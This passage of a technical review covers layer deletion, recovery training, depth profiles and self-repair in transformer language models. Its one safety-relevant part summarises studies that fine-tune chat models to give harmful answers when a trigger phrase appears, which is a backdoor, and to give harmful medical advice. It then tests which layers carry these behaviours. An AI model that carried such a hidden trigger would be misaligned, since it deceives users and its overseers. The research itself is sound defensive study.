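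x₁ = b₁ × Attention(x) + s₁x

x₂ = b₂ × MLP(x₁) + s₂x₁.

In the intact model, all four scaling factors are 1, and setting b₁ to 0 skips the attention part. The method repeatedly finds the attention part whose removal does the least harm, skips it, and adjusts the other scaling factors to compensate. With four attention parts skipped, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept an average of 98.65% of its scores on five tests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 98.1%.

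Those averages reflect a careful choice of attention parts as well as the scaling. Eyceoz and colleagues tested scaling more directly by skipping four arbitrary attention parts near the middle of Llama, in layers 14, 17, 21 and 24. Without scaling, the GSM8K score dropped drastically, while the other scores stayed within a few points of the original. Scaling recovered a significant part of the GSM8K loss without changing any weights, so the remaining parts could still do much of what GSM8K requires. It also brought the model's internal states closer to the original ones. At layer 19, their measure of the difference fell from 0.26 to 0.11.

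Besides correcting a mismatch, scaling can make up for a missing contribution. If one of three shares of 2 is missing, multiplying the other two by 1.5 restores the total of 6. Eyceoz and colleagues trained the scaling factors on GSM8K questions, so the models may also have learned something about the task. When answers were scored under a strict format rule, Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 17.7% with every attention part in place to 39.2% with four skipped. The averages above exclude this strict score.

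Yun, Jo and colleagues (*Ghosted Layers*, 2026) used a more powerful correction after deleting a span of whole layers. They collected the intact model's states before and after the span, then calculated the matrix M that best predicts what the deleted layers would have added. Where the layers were removed, the shortened model changes the state x to x + xM. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.8% on nine multiple-choice tests when intact, 42.6% after a span of 7 of its 32 layers was deleted, and 60.0% when the matrix was added to the shortened model.

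The matrix M recovered about 69% of the loss, but not all of that loss came from mismatch, because M contains nearly 17 million numbers and can also redo any part of the deleted computation that is a linear function of the stream. The choice of layers mattered almost as much as the repair. When the seven layers were chosen with ShortGPT's method, the model scored 57.1% with no correction.

### Restoring the ability to write answers

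*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that deleting layers harms written answers more than multiple-choice ones, and that a shortened model can often still pick an answer it no longer produces unaided. In *ShortOPD* (2026), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues from ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to restore shortened models' ability to write answers in mathematics, programming and open-ended tasks.

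Zhang and colleagues first deleted 4 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its GSM8K score on a single attempt fell from 88.1% to 49.0%, but with 64 attempts per problem it solved 91.2% of the problems at least once. They conclude that correct answers are "demoted, not erased". Comparing that 91.2% with the intact model's 88.1% favours the damaged model, because the intact one had only one attempt. On HumanEval, a programming test, the damaged model scored 2.7% with one attempt and only 20.1% with 64, while the intact model scored 75.0% with one.

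After larger deletions, models almost never answer hard problems correctly. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) collected 2,048 responses to each of 30 AIME competition problems from each shortened model, or 61,440 responses per model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave 226 correct answers with 30% of its layers removed and 7 with 40% removed. GLM-4.7-Flash gave one with 25% removed. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have produced about 61 correct answers.

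Zhang and colleagues then deleted nine layers, a quarter of the total, which lowered the model's average score over eight kinds of task from 75.2 to 5.7. To restore its performance, they had the shortened model write responses and used the intact model to compute next-token probabilities at every position in them. They then trained the shortened model to bring its probabilities closer to the intact model's. Early responses often ended in loops, so they kept responses short at first and allowed longer ones as the model improved.

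One pass through the training prompts raised the average to 48.5, and three passes raised it to 55.4, about 74% of the original average. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 21.2 after one pass, even though both versions had the same 27 layers. The score after recovery therefore depends heavily on the training method and is a poor measure of what the deleted layers contributed.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, barely helped, and the model solved less than 1% of GSM8K problems afterwards. This method can make an answer more likely only if the model already gives it sometimes, and with nine layers missing the model gave almost no correct answers. At this point the distillation was probably teaching the model skills it could no longer use, not just making existing answers more likely.

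The researchers also left out one kind of training prompt at a time, keeping the total number of prompts the same.

| Recovery prompts | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maths, code and general | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Without maths | 8.0 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Without code | 58.5 | 33.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
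| Without general instructions | 54.2 | 28.8 | 48.2 | 50.2 |

The shortened model recovered little of its ability in mathematics or programming without training prompts of that kind. If the deletion had caused one general mismatch, training on any two kinds of prompt should have repaired it for the third. The result suggests that the shortened model relearned these abilities from the intact model. Another possibility is that mathematics and programming put the residual stream into different states, so each needs its own correction.

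The same approach could help locate a fine-tuned behaviour. If the behaviour returns after recovery training on data with no examples of it, the remaining layers probably still contained much of it. If it returns only when the data includes examples, the model may have relearned it from them.

Fine-tuned behaviour may also be unusually easy to damage. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and parts of the MLPs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 30% removed, its score for following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly and were still above half their original level with 50% removed. Instruction following comes largely from fine-tuning, but tests of it also require exact compliance, so small errors lower the score more.

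### Where recovery stops

Some losses have proved hard to reverse. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers from three models, then retrained all the remaining weights on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. On the test problems, accuracy rose from close to zero to 51.5% for Llama (79.3% when intact) and 65.2% for Qwen (89.4% when intact). Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

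Shrestha and colleagues also found a lasting loss on their one-token arithmetic test. In a separate experiment with general instruction data, Llama recovered to about 50% on this test, compared with 60% before the deletion. Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 with half its layers removed, remained poor at simple arithmetic even after about 94 billion tokens of further training. Shrestha and colleagues do not conclude that recovery is impossible, and Minitron's developers reported better results after additional fine-tuning on maths, code and instructions.

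In an appendix to *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues report that recovery fine-tuning improved performance when they skipped a few layers but harmed it when they skipped too many.

### Preparing a model for missing layers

A developer can also prepare a model for deletion in advance. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, did this with LayerDrop, which skips layers at random during training. Each layer turns x into

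x + Q × Layer(x),

where Q is 0 with a chosen probability and 1 otherwise. LayerDrop builds on stochastic depth, a 2016 method that skipped layers at random to speed up the training of image classifiers. AdapterDrop's random removal of lower adapters works on a similar principle.

Fan and colleagues trained a 16-layer language model with LayerDrop, skipping each layer with probability 0.2 during training, and then deleted every other layer. The remaining eight-layer model had a perplexity of 20.78. Further training lowered this only to 20.56, because the model had already learned to work with layers missing. A similar model trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same kind of deletion, although the intact models had similar perplexities, 18.3 with LayerDrop and 18.7 without it.

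The model did not tolerate every pattern of deletion, and removing the first or last half of the layers was particularly harmful. With a skipping probability of 0.2, any given layer is missing in a fifth of training steps, but a given run of eight consecutive layers is missing in only about one step in 390,000. Training therefore often produces single-layer gaps like those left by deleting every other layer, but almost never a gap as long as the one left by deleting half the model in one piece.

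Training with LayerDrop can therefore make a model's layers redundant, in the sense that the model keeps most of its performance when some are deleted, without further training. The remaining layers need not be exact copies of the deleted ones. Random skipping may spread the same information over several layers, or it may make each layer less sensitive to changes in its input, and deleting layers afterwards does not show which of these happened.

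## Gradual and abrupt change across depth

The experiments described so far remove, replace or retrain part of a model. A researcher can also leave the fine-tuned model intact and measure how far it differs from the base model at each depth. The resulting curve is called a profile. A researcher cannot safely infer from a smooth profile that many layers share the fine-tuned behaviour, or from a jump that one layer produces it, because the shape of a profile depends on the measure, and measurements of an intact model cannot show what it would do without a given layer.

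### What each measure records

The simplest measure is the relative size of each layer's weight change, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, which is the norm of the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights divided by the norm of the base weights. This ignores what the weights do, so a large change scores higher than a small one even when only the small one affects the model's answers.

CKA compares the states that the two models produce. The researcher runs the same texts through both and collects the states at one depth in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting the average row from each table, the researcher computes

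CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way relative to one another. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes, rotating or rescaling all the states leaves CKA unchanged, and the score does not identify which features two models share.

CKA subtracts the average, so it stays at exactly 1 if fine-tuning adds the same vector to every state, such as a push towards a formal tone. The score also gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. Suppose the variance along one direction is 100 times that along another. If fine-tuning leaves the first direction alone and completely replaces the information in the second, CKA falls only to 0.9999. To reduce this problem, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five vector entries with the highest variance before computing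 the score.

CKA can also show a large change when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that learned to lower their CKA score without changing their predictions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed CKA for comparing networks, calls measuring similarity between representations an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of the states a score should capture.

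Researchers using vocabulary projection report the probability of a particular token after each layer, the KL divergence from the final prediction, or how many of the few highest-scoring tokens are of a given kind.

None of these measures is causal. The state after layer 20 contains whatever layers 1–20 added, so a difference there may have begun in layer 3. Subtracting the value at layer 19 isolates the change across layer 20, but that change may only be a response to a difference that arose in an earlier layer, or it may have no effect on the answer.

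### Steady contributions can look sudden

Suppose a 20-layer model is fine-tuned to give a new token a higher probability than an old one. The logit gap (the new token's logit minus the old one's) starts at −12 and rises by 0.75 in each layer, so it ends at +3. If these are the only two candidates, the new token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| After layer | Logit gap | Probability of the new token |
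|---|---|---|
| 4 | −9 | 0.01% |
| 8 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 12 | −3 | 5% |
| 14 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 18 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 20 | +3 | 95% |

The first 12 layers add 9 of the 15 logits but raise the probability by only 5 points, while the last eight add 6 logits and raise it by 90 points. If the other layers' contributions stay the same, removing any one layer's contribution, whether layer 3's or layer 19's, lowers the final gap to 2.25 and the probability to 90%.

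Counting the German tokens in the top ten makes the change look even more abrupt. Suppose ten German tokens rise together past ten English ones at 0.75 logits per layer, and the scores within each group span 1.5 logits. The first German token enters the top ten when it passes the lowest English token, and the last enters when it passes the highest. Between these points, the German tokens gain 3 logits on the English ones, so the count goes from zero to ten in four layers. The late appearance of German tokens in Alabi's adapted models was measured with such a count, so it is compatible with steady contributions from many layers.

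Plotting the gap itself avoids this distortion, but the output matrix may still be unable to decode the intermediate states. If it can decode the earlier contributions only after the last layer has transformed them, the gap will stay at −12 until then and jump by 15.

Researchers who reduce a profile to a single depth also have to choose a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 5% places the change at layer 12 and a threshold of 50% places it at layer 16. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's long solutions. Two of their measures were the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum and the layer where the overlap with the final top five tokens first exceeds 30%. For the smallest pair of models, on GSM8K maths problems, the KL measure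 gave layer 22 before fine-tuning and layer 1 after it, while the overlap measure gave layer 23 for both. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that such measures are somewhat unstable.

Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, use a similar measure but count only layers after the KL divergence peaks, which helps exclude accidental early crossings of the threshold. They still have to choose that threshold, and they call all such measures imperfect proxies.

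### A smooth curve can hide one important layer

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose fine-tuning makes each of 20 layers add an extra vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The distance between the fine-tuned and base states after ℓ layers is then √ℓ, which rises smoothly from 1 after the first layer to 3.2 after the tenth and 4.5 after the last.

Now suppose that only the vector from layer 10 affects the answer. Reverting layer 10 removes the behaviour, and reverting any other layer leaves it intact. The distance curve has no bump at layer 10, because the distance weights all 20 vectors equally. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the smooth curve that the behaviour is distributed.

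A profile may also barely change when a model's behaviour changes a great deal. Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no significant difference in effective depth between models trained to reason at length and the models they came from. In both models of the 48-layer pair, layers switched from mostly cancelling what is in the stream to mostly strengthening it at layer 30, when measured on GSM8K. They suggest that the better reasoning comes from writing more steps, not from deeper computation for each token. The profile measures how far up the model a prediction settles, which can stay the same when the prediction changes.

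The layers whose weights change most are not necessarily the most important ones either. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. Weights changed more towards the top, as in Zhao and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, but the change correlated most strongly with improvement in test scores about 60% of the way up.

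This correlation is calculated across training runs, so it depends on how much each layer's change varied from run to run. If the top layers changed by a similar large amount in every run, their change would show little correlation with the scores even if every improvement required those layers. Better training data might also raise the scores and, separately, change the middle layers more. Harada and colleagues' result therefore does not establish that the middle layers produce the improvement.

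### Where 240 fine-tuning runs changed the states

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured profiles in 240 runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers, and the other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text without attention. Each run continued training on sentences from Wikipedia. Some runs kept the model's original objective of predicting words, and others used a different one, such as SimCSE, which trains a model to produce vectors that represent whole sentences. None used instructions or human preferences.

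Billa ran 290 texts through each model before and after training and compared the states at seven depths, from 10% of the way up the model to the output. The comparison used two measures, 1 − CKA and Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two sets of states after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. It runs from 0 for states that match after rotation to about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven values. A positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output.

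The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs across five training settings, including LoRA and freezing the bottom half of the model. Billa concludes that change concentrates near the output. However, changes to the states accumulate from layer to layer, so the slope would probably be positive even if fine-tuning altered every layer equally.

The slope can also be positive when the largest change is below the output. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance rose from 0.13 at the lowest depth to 1.18 at 40% of the depth, then fell to 0.57 at the output. The fitted slope was still 0.418. In 8 of this model's 20 runs under the five settings, the distance was greater at some lower depth than at the output, so later layers can reduce a difference as well as add to it.

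How abrupt the change looks depends on the measure. When OPT-125m continued its original training, Procrustes distance rose from 0.007 at the lowest depth to 0.075 at 90% of the depth and 0.278 at the output. At the same depths, 1 − CKA was 0.000 until the output, where it was 0.081. Both measures jump at the output, but only Procrustes distance shows the gradual rise before that. A few directions with very high variance could cause this difference. In the earlier example with two directions, 1 − CKA is 0.0001 while the Procrustes distance is 0.14.

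To compare models, Billa divided the CKA change at the output by the sum of the changes at all seven depths, which gave 41% for BERT-base, 98% for GPT-2 medium and 100% for OPT-125m. The value at each depth includes change from the layers below, so these percentages don't measure the last layer's own contribution. If every layer moved the states the same distance in the same direction, the output's share would be 25% for a measure proportional to the total distance moved, and about 34% for 1 − CKA, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. BERT-base's 41% is therefore not far from steady accumulation. For the OPT run described above, the same calculation with Procrustes distance gives 56% instead of 100%.

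### Giving every layer the same relative update

Later layers are closer to the loss and may receive larger updates, which could explain the upward slopes. Billa tested this with a control called equal-step. After each training step, it rescales every layer's update so that

‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ = 0.001,

without changing the update's direction. If the slope comes only from larger updates near the output, it should disappear.

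Billa applied the control to five small transformers with four objectives each, then to two larger ones trained to predict the next word. Some of these models have sequential blocks, where the feed-forward part receives the attention part's output, and others have parallel blocks, where both parts receive the same state. The figures below are Procrustes slopes.

| Model | Blocks | Word prediction, ordinary | Word prediction, equal-step | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal-step |
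|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | – |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | – |

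Across all four objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 runs on the small sequential models but in only 3 of 8 on the small parallel ones, and one of those three slopes was only 0.018. This difference did not hold in the larger models, where the slope weakened in OPT and grew in Pythia. Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, whose mix depends on the architecture, the objective and model size.

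As well as removing a difference in update size, the control can amplify noise. With SimCSE, the lower layers of OPT-125m normally receive almost no gradient, and rescaling turns that weak signal into large, mostly random updates. The Procrustes distance at the lowest depth rose from 0.009 to 1.19, close to the maximum of 1.41, which left little room for it to increase at higher layers. The distance can also vary considerably with depth even when the slope is zero. In Pythia-160m's equal-step run on word prediction, it was 0.37 at the lowest depth, 0.96 at 40% of the depth and 0.48 at the output.

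A slope that remains under the control also doesn't show that the upper layers learned more. Equal updates can still accumulate in the residual stream, and the same relative change in weights can have different effects in different layers. Billa notes that the control equalises changes to the parameters, not their effect on the model's behaviour.

In a small follow-up, Billa trained LoRA only in the layers where the profile showed the most change, and compared this with training the same number of weights in random layers. In Mamba, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base trained to predict hidden words, they did worse, with a final loss of 2.44 against 2.31 for random layers. Spreading LoRA over every layer gave a loss of 2.26.

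### Predicting which layers will matter

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used CKA to compare layers within one model before fine-tuning. They averaged each layer's CKA with its two neighbours on either side. A low average means the states change quickly at that depth. They then fine-tuned the model and ran an omit test, reverting five consecutive layers at a time and measuring the loss on held-out examples.

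In five models already trained for chat or instruction following, the lower a layer's CKA, the higher the loss tended to be after reverting it. The rank correlations ranged from −0.51 to −0.97 across five datasets. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the states changed most between layers 8 and 14, and reverting layers near the middle did the most damage. Layers ranked similarly across datasets, so the ranking seems to depend more on the model than on what fine-tuning teaches it.

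The prediction failed for the original LLaMA-2-7B, which had no chat training, with correlations from −0.31 to +0.15. CKA may therefore predict where further training will matter in a chat model but not where the first fine-tuning will matter. As in the RankLLaMA study, neighbouring windows also overlap heavily, here sharing four of their five layers, so the strong correlations come from fewer independent observations than there are windows.

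Even a strong correlation doesn't show that fine-tuning put more of the behaviour into those layers, because any disturbance may do more damage where the states are changing quickly. Making random weight changes of the same size in each window would help separate these explanations.

Liu and colleagues also froze layers while training on a dataset that taught models to give harmful answers when a request contained a trigger phrase. When they trained every layer of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, GPT-4 gave 35.0% of the model's answers the highest harmfulness score. The share fell to 9.0% when they froze the five layers with the lowest CKA, but it also fell, to 17.7%, when they froze the five with the highest. So the supposedly less critical layers also helped the model learn the behaviour, although training fewer layers may simply have slowed learning.

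*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) followed a CKA profile with a causal test on a small Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. The fine-tuned model's states diverged from the original model's in the last three layers, most in the third-to-last. Copying the original state into the fine-tuned model at that layer raised the average safety rating from 1.97 to 3.73 out of 5, slightly above the original model's 3.57. It also increased how often the model recommended urgent care by 11.8 percentage points, while copying the state at the third layer gave no significant increase.

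The test confirms that the difference in states affects the advice. It doesn't show that the third-to-last layer creates that difference, because copying a state there also undoes the effects of fine-tuning in all earlier layers. Even if every layer contributed equally, copying there would work much better than copying at layer 3. Reverting the weights of the third-to-last layer alone would test whether that layer is necessary.

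### What later layers contribute

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, combined profiles with layer skipping, mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. The length of each layer's output, divided by the length of the residual stream, dropped sharply near the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Part of the decline is expected because the stream grows with depth, so an output of the same length becomes a smaller fraction of it. At about the same point, vocabulary projection showed intermediate predictions beginning to move rapidly towards the final one.

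Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer in turn and measured how much the outputs of the layers above it changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect. The later layers were still about as important as the earlier ones for predicting the current token, which is more than their small outputs might suggest and less than the projection might. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

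This is consistent with Belrose and colleagues' finding that skipping almost any single layer barely raises the loss, because a layer can have a large effect on a few tokens and little effect on the average. Belrose and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, whereas Csordás and colleagues looked for the largest effect across tokens and prompts.

Skipping layers in the second half of the model only at earlier tokens had little effect on predictions for later ones, so these layers seem to add little that later predictions depend on. The second half resembles the toy model with small shares, while the first half has more of the dependence between layers found in the chain model.

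These results describe how a whole model uses its layers, so they don't show where fine-tuning changed it. A late layer may make a useful adjustment that it already made before fine-tuning. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on mathematics, and for most examples it still did not use more layers for longer calculations. Small models trained from scratch on such problems did use more, so fine-tuning may often keep the base model's division of work between layers.

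### What a profile supports under each toy model

A gradual rise in CKA change or state distance is consistent with all four toy models, because a layer can alter the states without affecting the behaviour. A gradual rise in the logit gap is better evidence for small shares, but a chain can also produce it. In the 20-layer example, each layer might add its 0.75 only if the layer below has added its own. Reverting layer 3 would then leave only the contributions of layers 1 and 2, and the final gap would be −10.5. If the shares are independent, the gap would be +2.25. If other layers can fully make up for layer 3, it would stay at +3.

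For an abrupt profile, the most informative test is to revert the layers before the jump. Suppose the new token's probability starts to rise noticeably after layer 12. The table shows the final logit gap expected under each arrangement if the intact model ends at +3 and reverting all 20 layers gives −12.

| Arrangement | Logit gap across depth | Layers 1–12 reverted | Layers 13–20 reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
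| Small shares | Rises steadily | −6 | −3 |
| Unused lower layers | Flat, then rises | +3 | −12 |
| Chain from lower to upper layers | Flat, then rises | −12 | −12 |
| Backup copy in the upper layers | Rises early, then flat | +3 | +3 |

The new token's probability would follow a similar curve for small shares, unused lower layers and a chain, staying near zero at first and rising late. Reverting layers 1–12 distinguishes the three cases. The backup copy produces a different curve, but an experimenter could easily mistake it for a behaviour that the lower layers produce alone. The upper layers in that arrangement add nothing until the lower ones fail, so no measurement of the intact model on its usual inputs would reveal the backup.

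## How remaining layers compensate for a removal

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model offset some of the damage from removing a layer. In an extreme case, a backup stays inactive until another layer is removed. Removing a layer can therefore look harmless even when that layer contributes a lot to the intact model's answer. Researchers detect self-repair by comparing the layer's direct effect with its total effect.

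The direct effect of a layer is how much its own output adds to an answer's logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can calculate this by applying the output matrix to that layer's term and holding everything else fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenter removes the layer and lets all later layers recompute their outputs. Suppose a layer directly adds 2 logits to the right answer, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.5. Later parts of the model must have made up the other 1.5. This 1.5 is a net figure, since some later layers may have added 1 logit less because they depended on the missing output, while others added 2.5 more.

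The same 1.5 logits can arise in different ways. In each sum in the table, the first number is the contribution of the rest of the model, the second is that of the removed layer, and the third, if present, is that of a later layer that responds to the removal.

| How the model offsets the loss | Intact model | Layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| A backup starts to contribute | 10 + 2 + 0 = 12 | 10 + 0 + 1.5 = 11.5 |
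| A suppressor stops subtracting | 11.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 12 | 11.5 + 0 + 0 = 11.5 |
| The final normalisation rescales the rest | (10 + 2) × 1 = 12 | (10 + 0) × 1.15 = 11.5 |

Only the backup makes the removed layer redundant. In the suppressor case, the layer and the suppressor together add 0.5 to the intact model's answer, so the small loss accurately measures what the two contribute as a pair. Rescaling happens because a transformer divides the final vector by a measure of its length before applying the output matrix. Removing a layer's output usually shortens the vector, so the remaining contributions count for more. Rescaling also raises the logits of strong wrong answers, so it can hardly change which token ranks first.

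Removing both the layer and the later part gives a positive interaction of 1.5 logits whether the later part is a backup or a suppressor, so a positive interaction alone doesn't show that it is a backup. The experimenter also has to remove the later part alone, which changes nothing if it is an idle backup and raises the answer's logit by 1.5 if it is a suppressor.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They removed a layer's attention part or MLP by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts, a method called resample ablation.

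McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because a removal also takes away information that later layers use. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, removing the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention parts hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

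Late MLPs also responded. In the intact model, they tended to lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less when the attention part promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Attention supplied more of the response to early removals, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs. Much of the apparent repair at that depth therefore came from MLPs lowering the token's logit less than before.

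Removing the earliest layers did a lot of damage even though their direct effects were close to zero, because they affect the output through the layers above them. A small direct effect is therefore no better evidence that a layer is unimportant than a small total effect is.

Earlier researchers had suggested that GPT-2 developed backups because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, and it still compensated for removed layers, so dropout isn't necessary for this. They speculate that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

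### Why repair is partial and noisy

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For the layer in the first example, this gives −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but removing them usually still caused a small loss. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

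Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no later attention part or MLP could respond to their removal. Only the final normalisation was left to explain it. If S is the number by which the model divides the final vector before the removal, and S′ the number after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost direct effect. The formula also helps explain the noise, because the first term depends on the size of the existing logit, not on the head's contribution to it.

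Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough because they had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing the output shrank the divisor every time on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while resample ablation did so on 91% of them.

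Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP that stopped suppressing the answer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the responding neurons differ between prompts. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten that responded most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

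### Standing opposition or a backup that switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a removal compares only two conditions, so it cannot show whether a later part of the model switches on after the removal or was responding in proportion to the signal all along. They therefore varied the signal's strength.

Four instruction-tuned models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between the one for a statement and the one for its opposite. The strength λ is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite. In this range, the contribution E of a later part roughly followed a straight line:

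E = own contribution + γλ.

If the slope γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the core's signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. An idle backup's contribution would stay level until the signal had weakened enough, then rise. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65–91% of the variance in contributions at two other strengths, depending on the model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

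This is good evidence for counterweights in one task. Ahmad and colleagues selected later parts whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood, so there could be backups among the parts they did not select. Backups and counterweights both seem to occur in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the right name, the effect of one later head grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, as a backup's would. Another later head lowered the right name's margin by 0.36 before the removal and raised it by 0.24 afterwards, so part of its response was to stop suppressing that name.

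Neighbouring layers also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. If two such vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Changing the size of the earlier layer's output also changed the size of the correction. Removing a layer should therefore remove some of the next layer's opposition to it. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still shows self-repair, so correction by the next layer cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

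### Whether fine-tuned changes are repaired

The counterweights and the corrections between neighbouring layers both appear before fine-tuning. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in the base versions of their models. Patrawala and colleagues examined OLMo 7B during its original training and saw no consistent correction 5% of the way through. By 21%, correction had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it strengthened from then on.

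Fine-tuning may strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the name-choosing task and tracked how much the rest of the model compensated for the removal of one head that copies the right name. This compensation grew steadily with training and then changed abruptly. The paper suggests that fine-tuning created more backup heads, but it calls the result an initial investigation.

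That experiment removed a whole head, including what the head did before fine-tuning. None of these studies reverted only the fine-tuned change in a layer and measured how much of the loss later layers compensated for. An experimenter could easily test this by reverting one layer, applying the output matrix to the difference between its fine-tuned and base outputs, and comparing this direct effect with the total change in the logit. If the direct effect were a drop of 2 in the logit but the total drop were only 0.5, the omit test would have understated the layer's own contribution by three quarters.

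Some compensation seems likely, because the parts of a base model that counteract a signal should also counteract it after fine-tuning has strengthened it. Their response is proportional to the signal, so they would hide the same fraction of a small change as of a large one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction between a part and the rest of the model shrinks as the changes to both get smaller, and vanishes where later layers respond linearly. If the same holds for weight changes, the combined effect of reverting small updates in two layers should be closer to the sum of their separate effects than it is when both layers are deleted.

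### Why ranking layers one at a time fails

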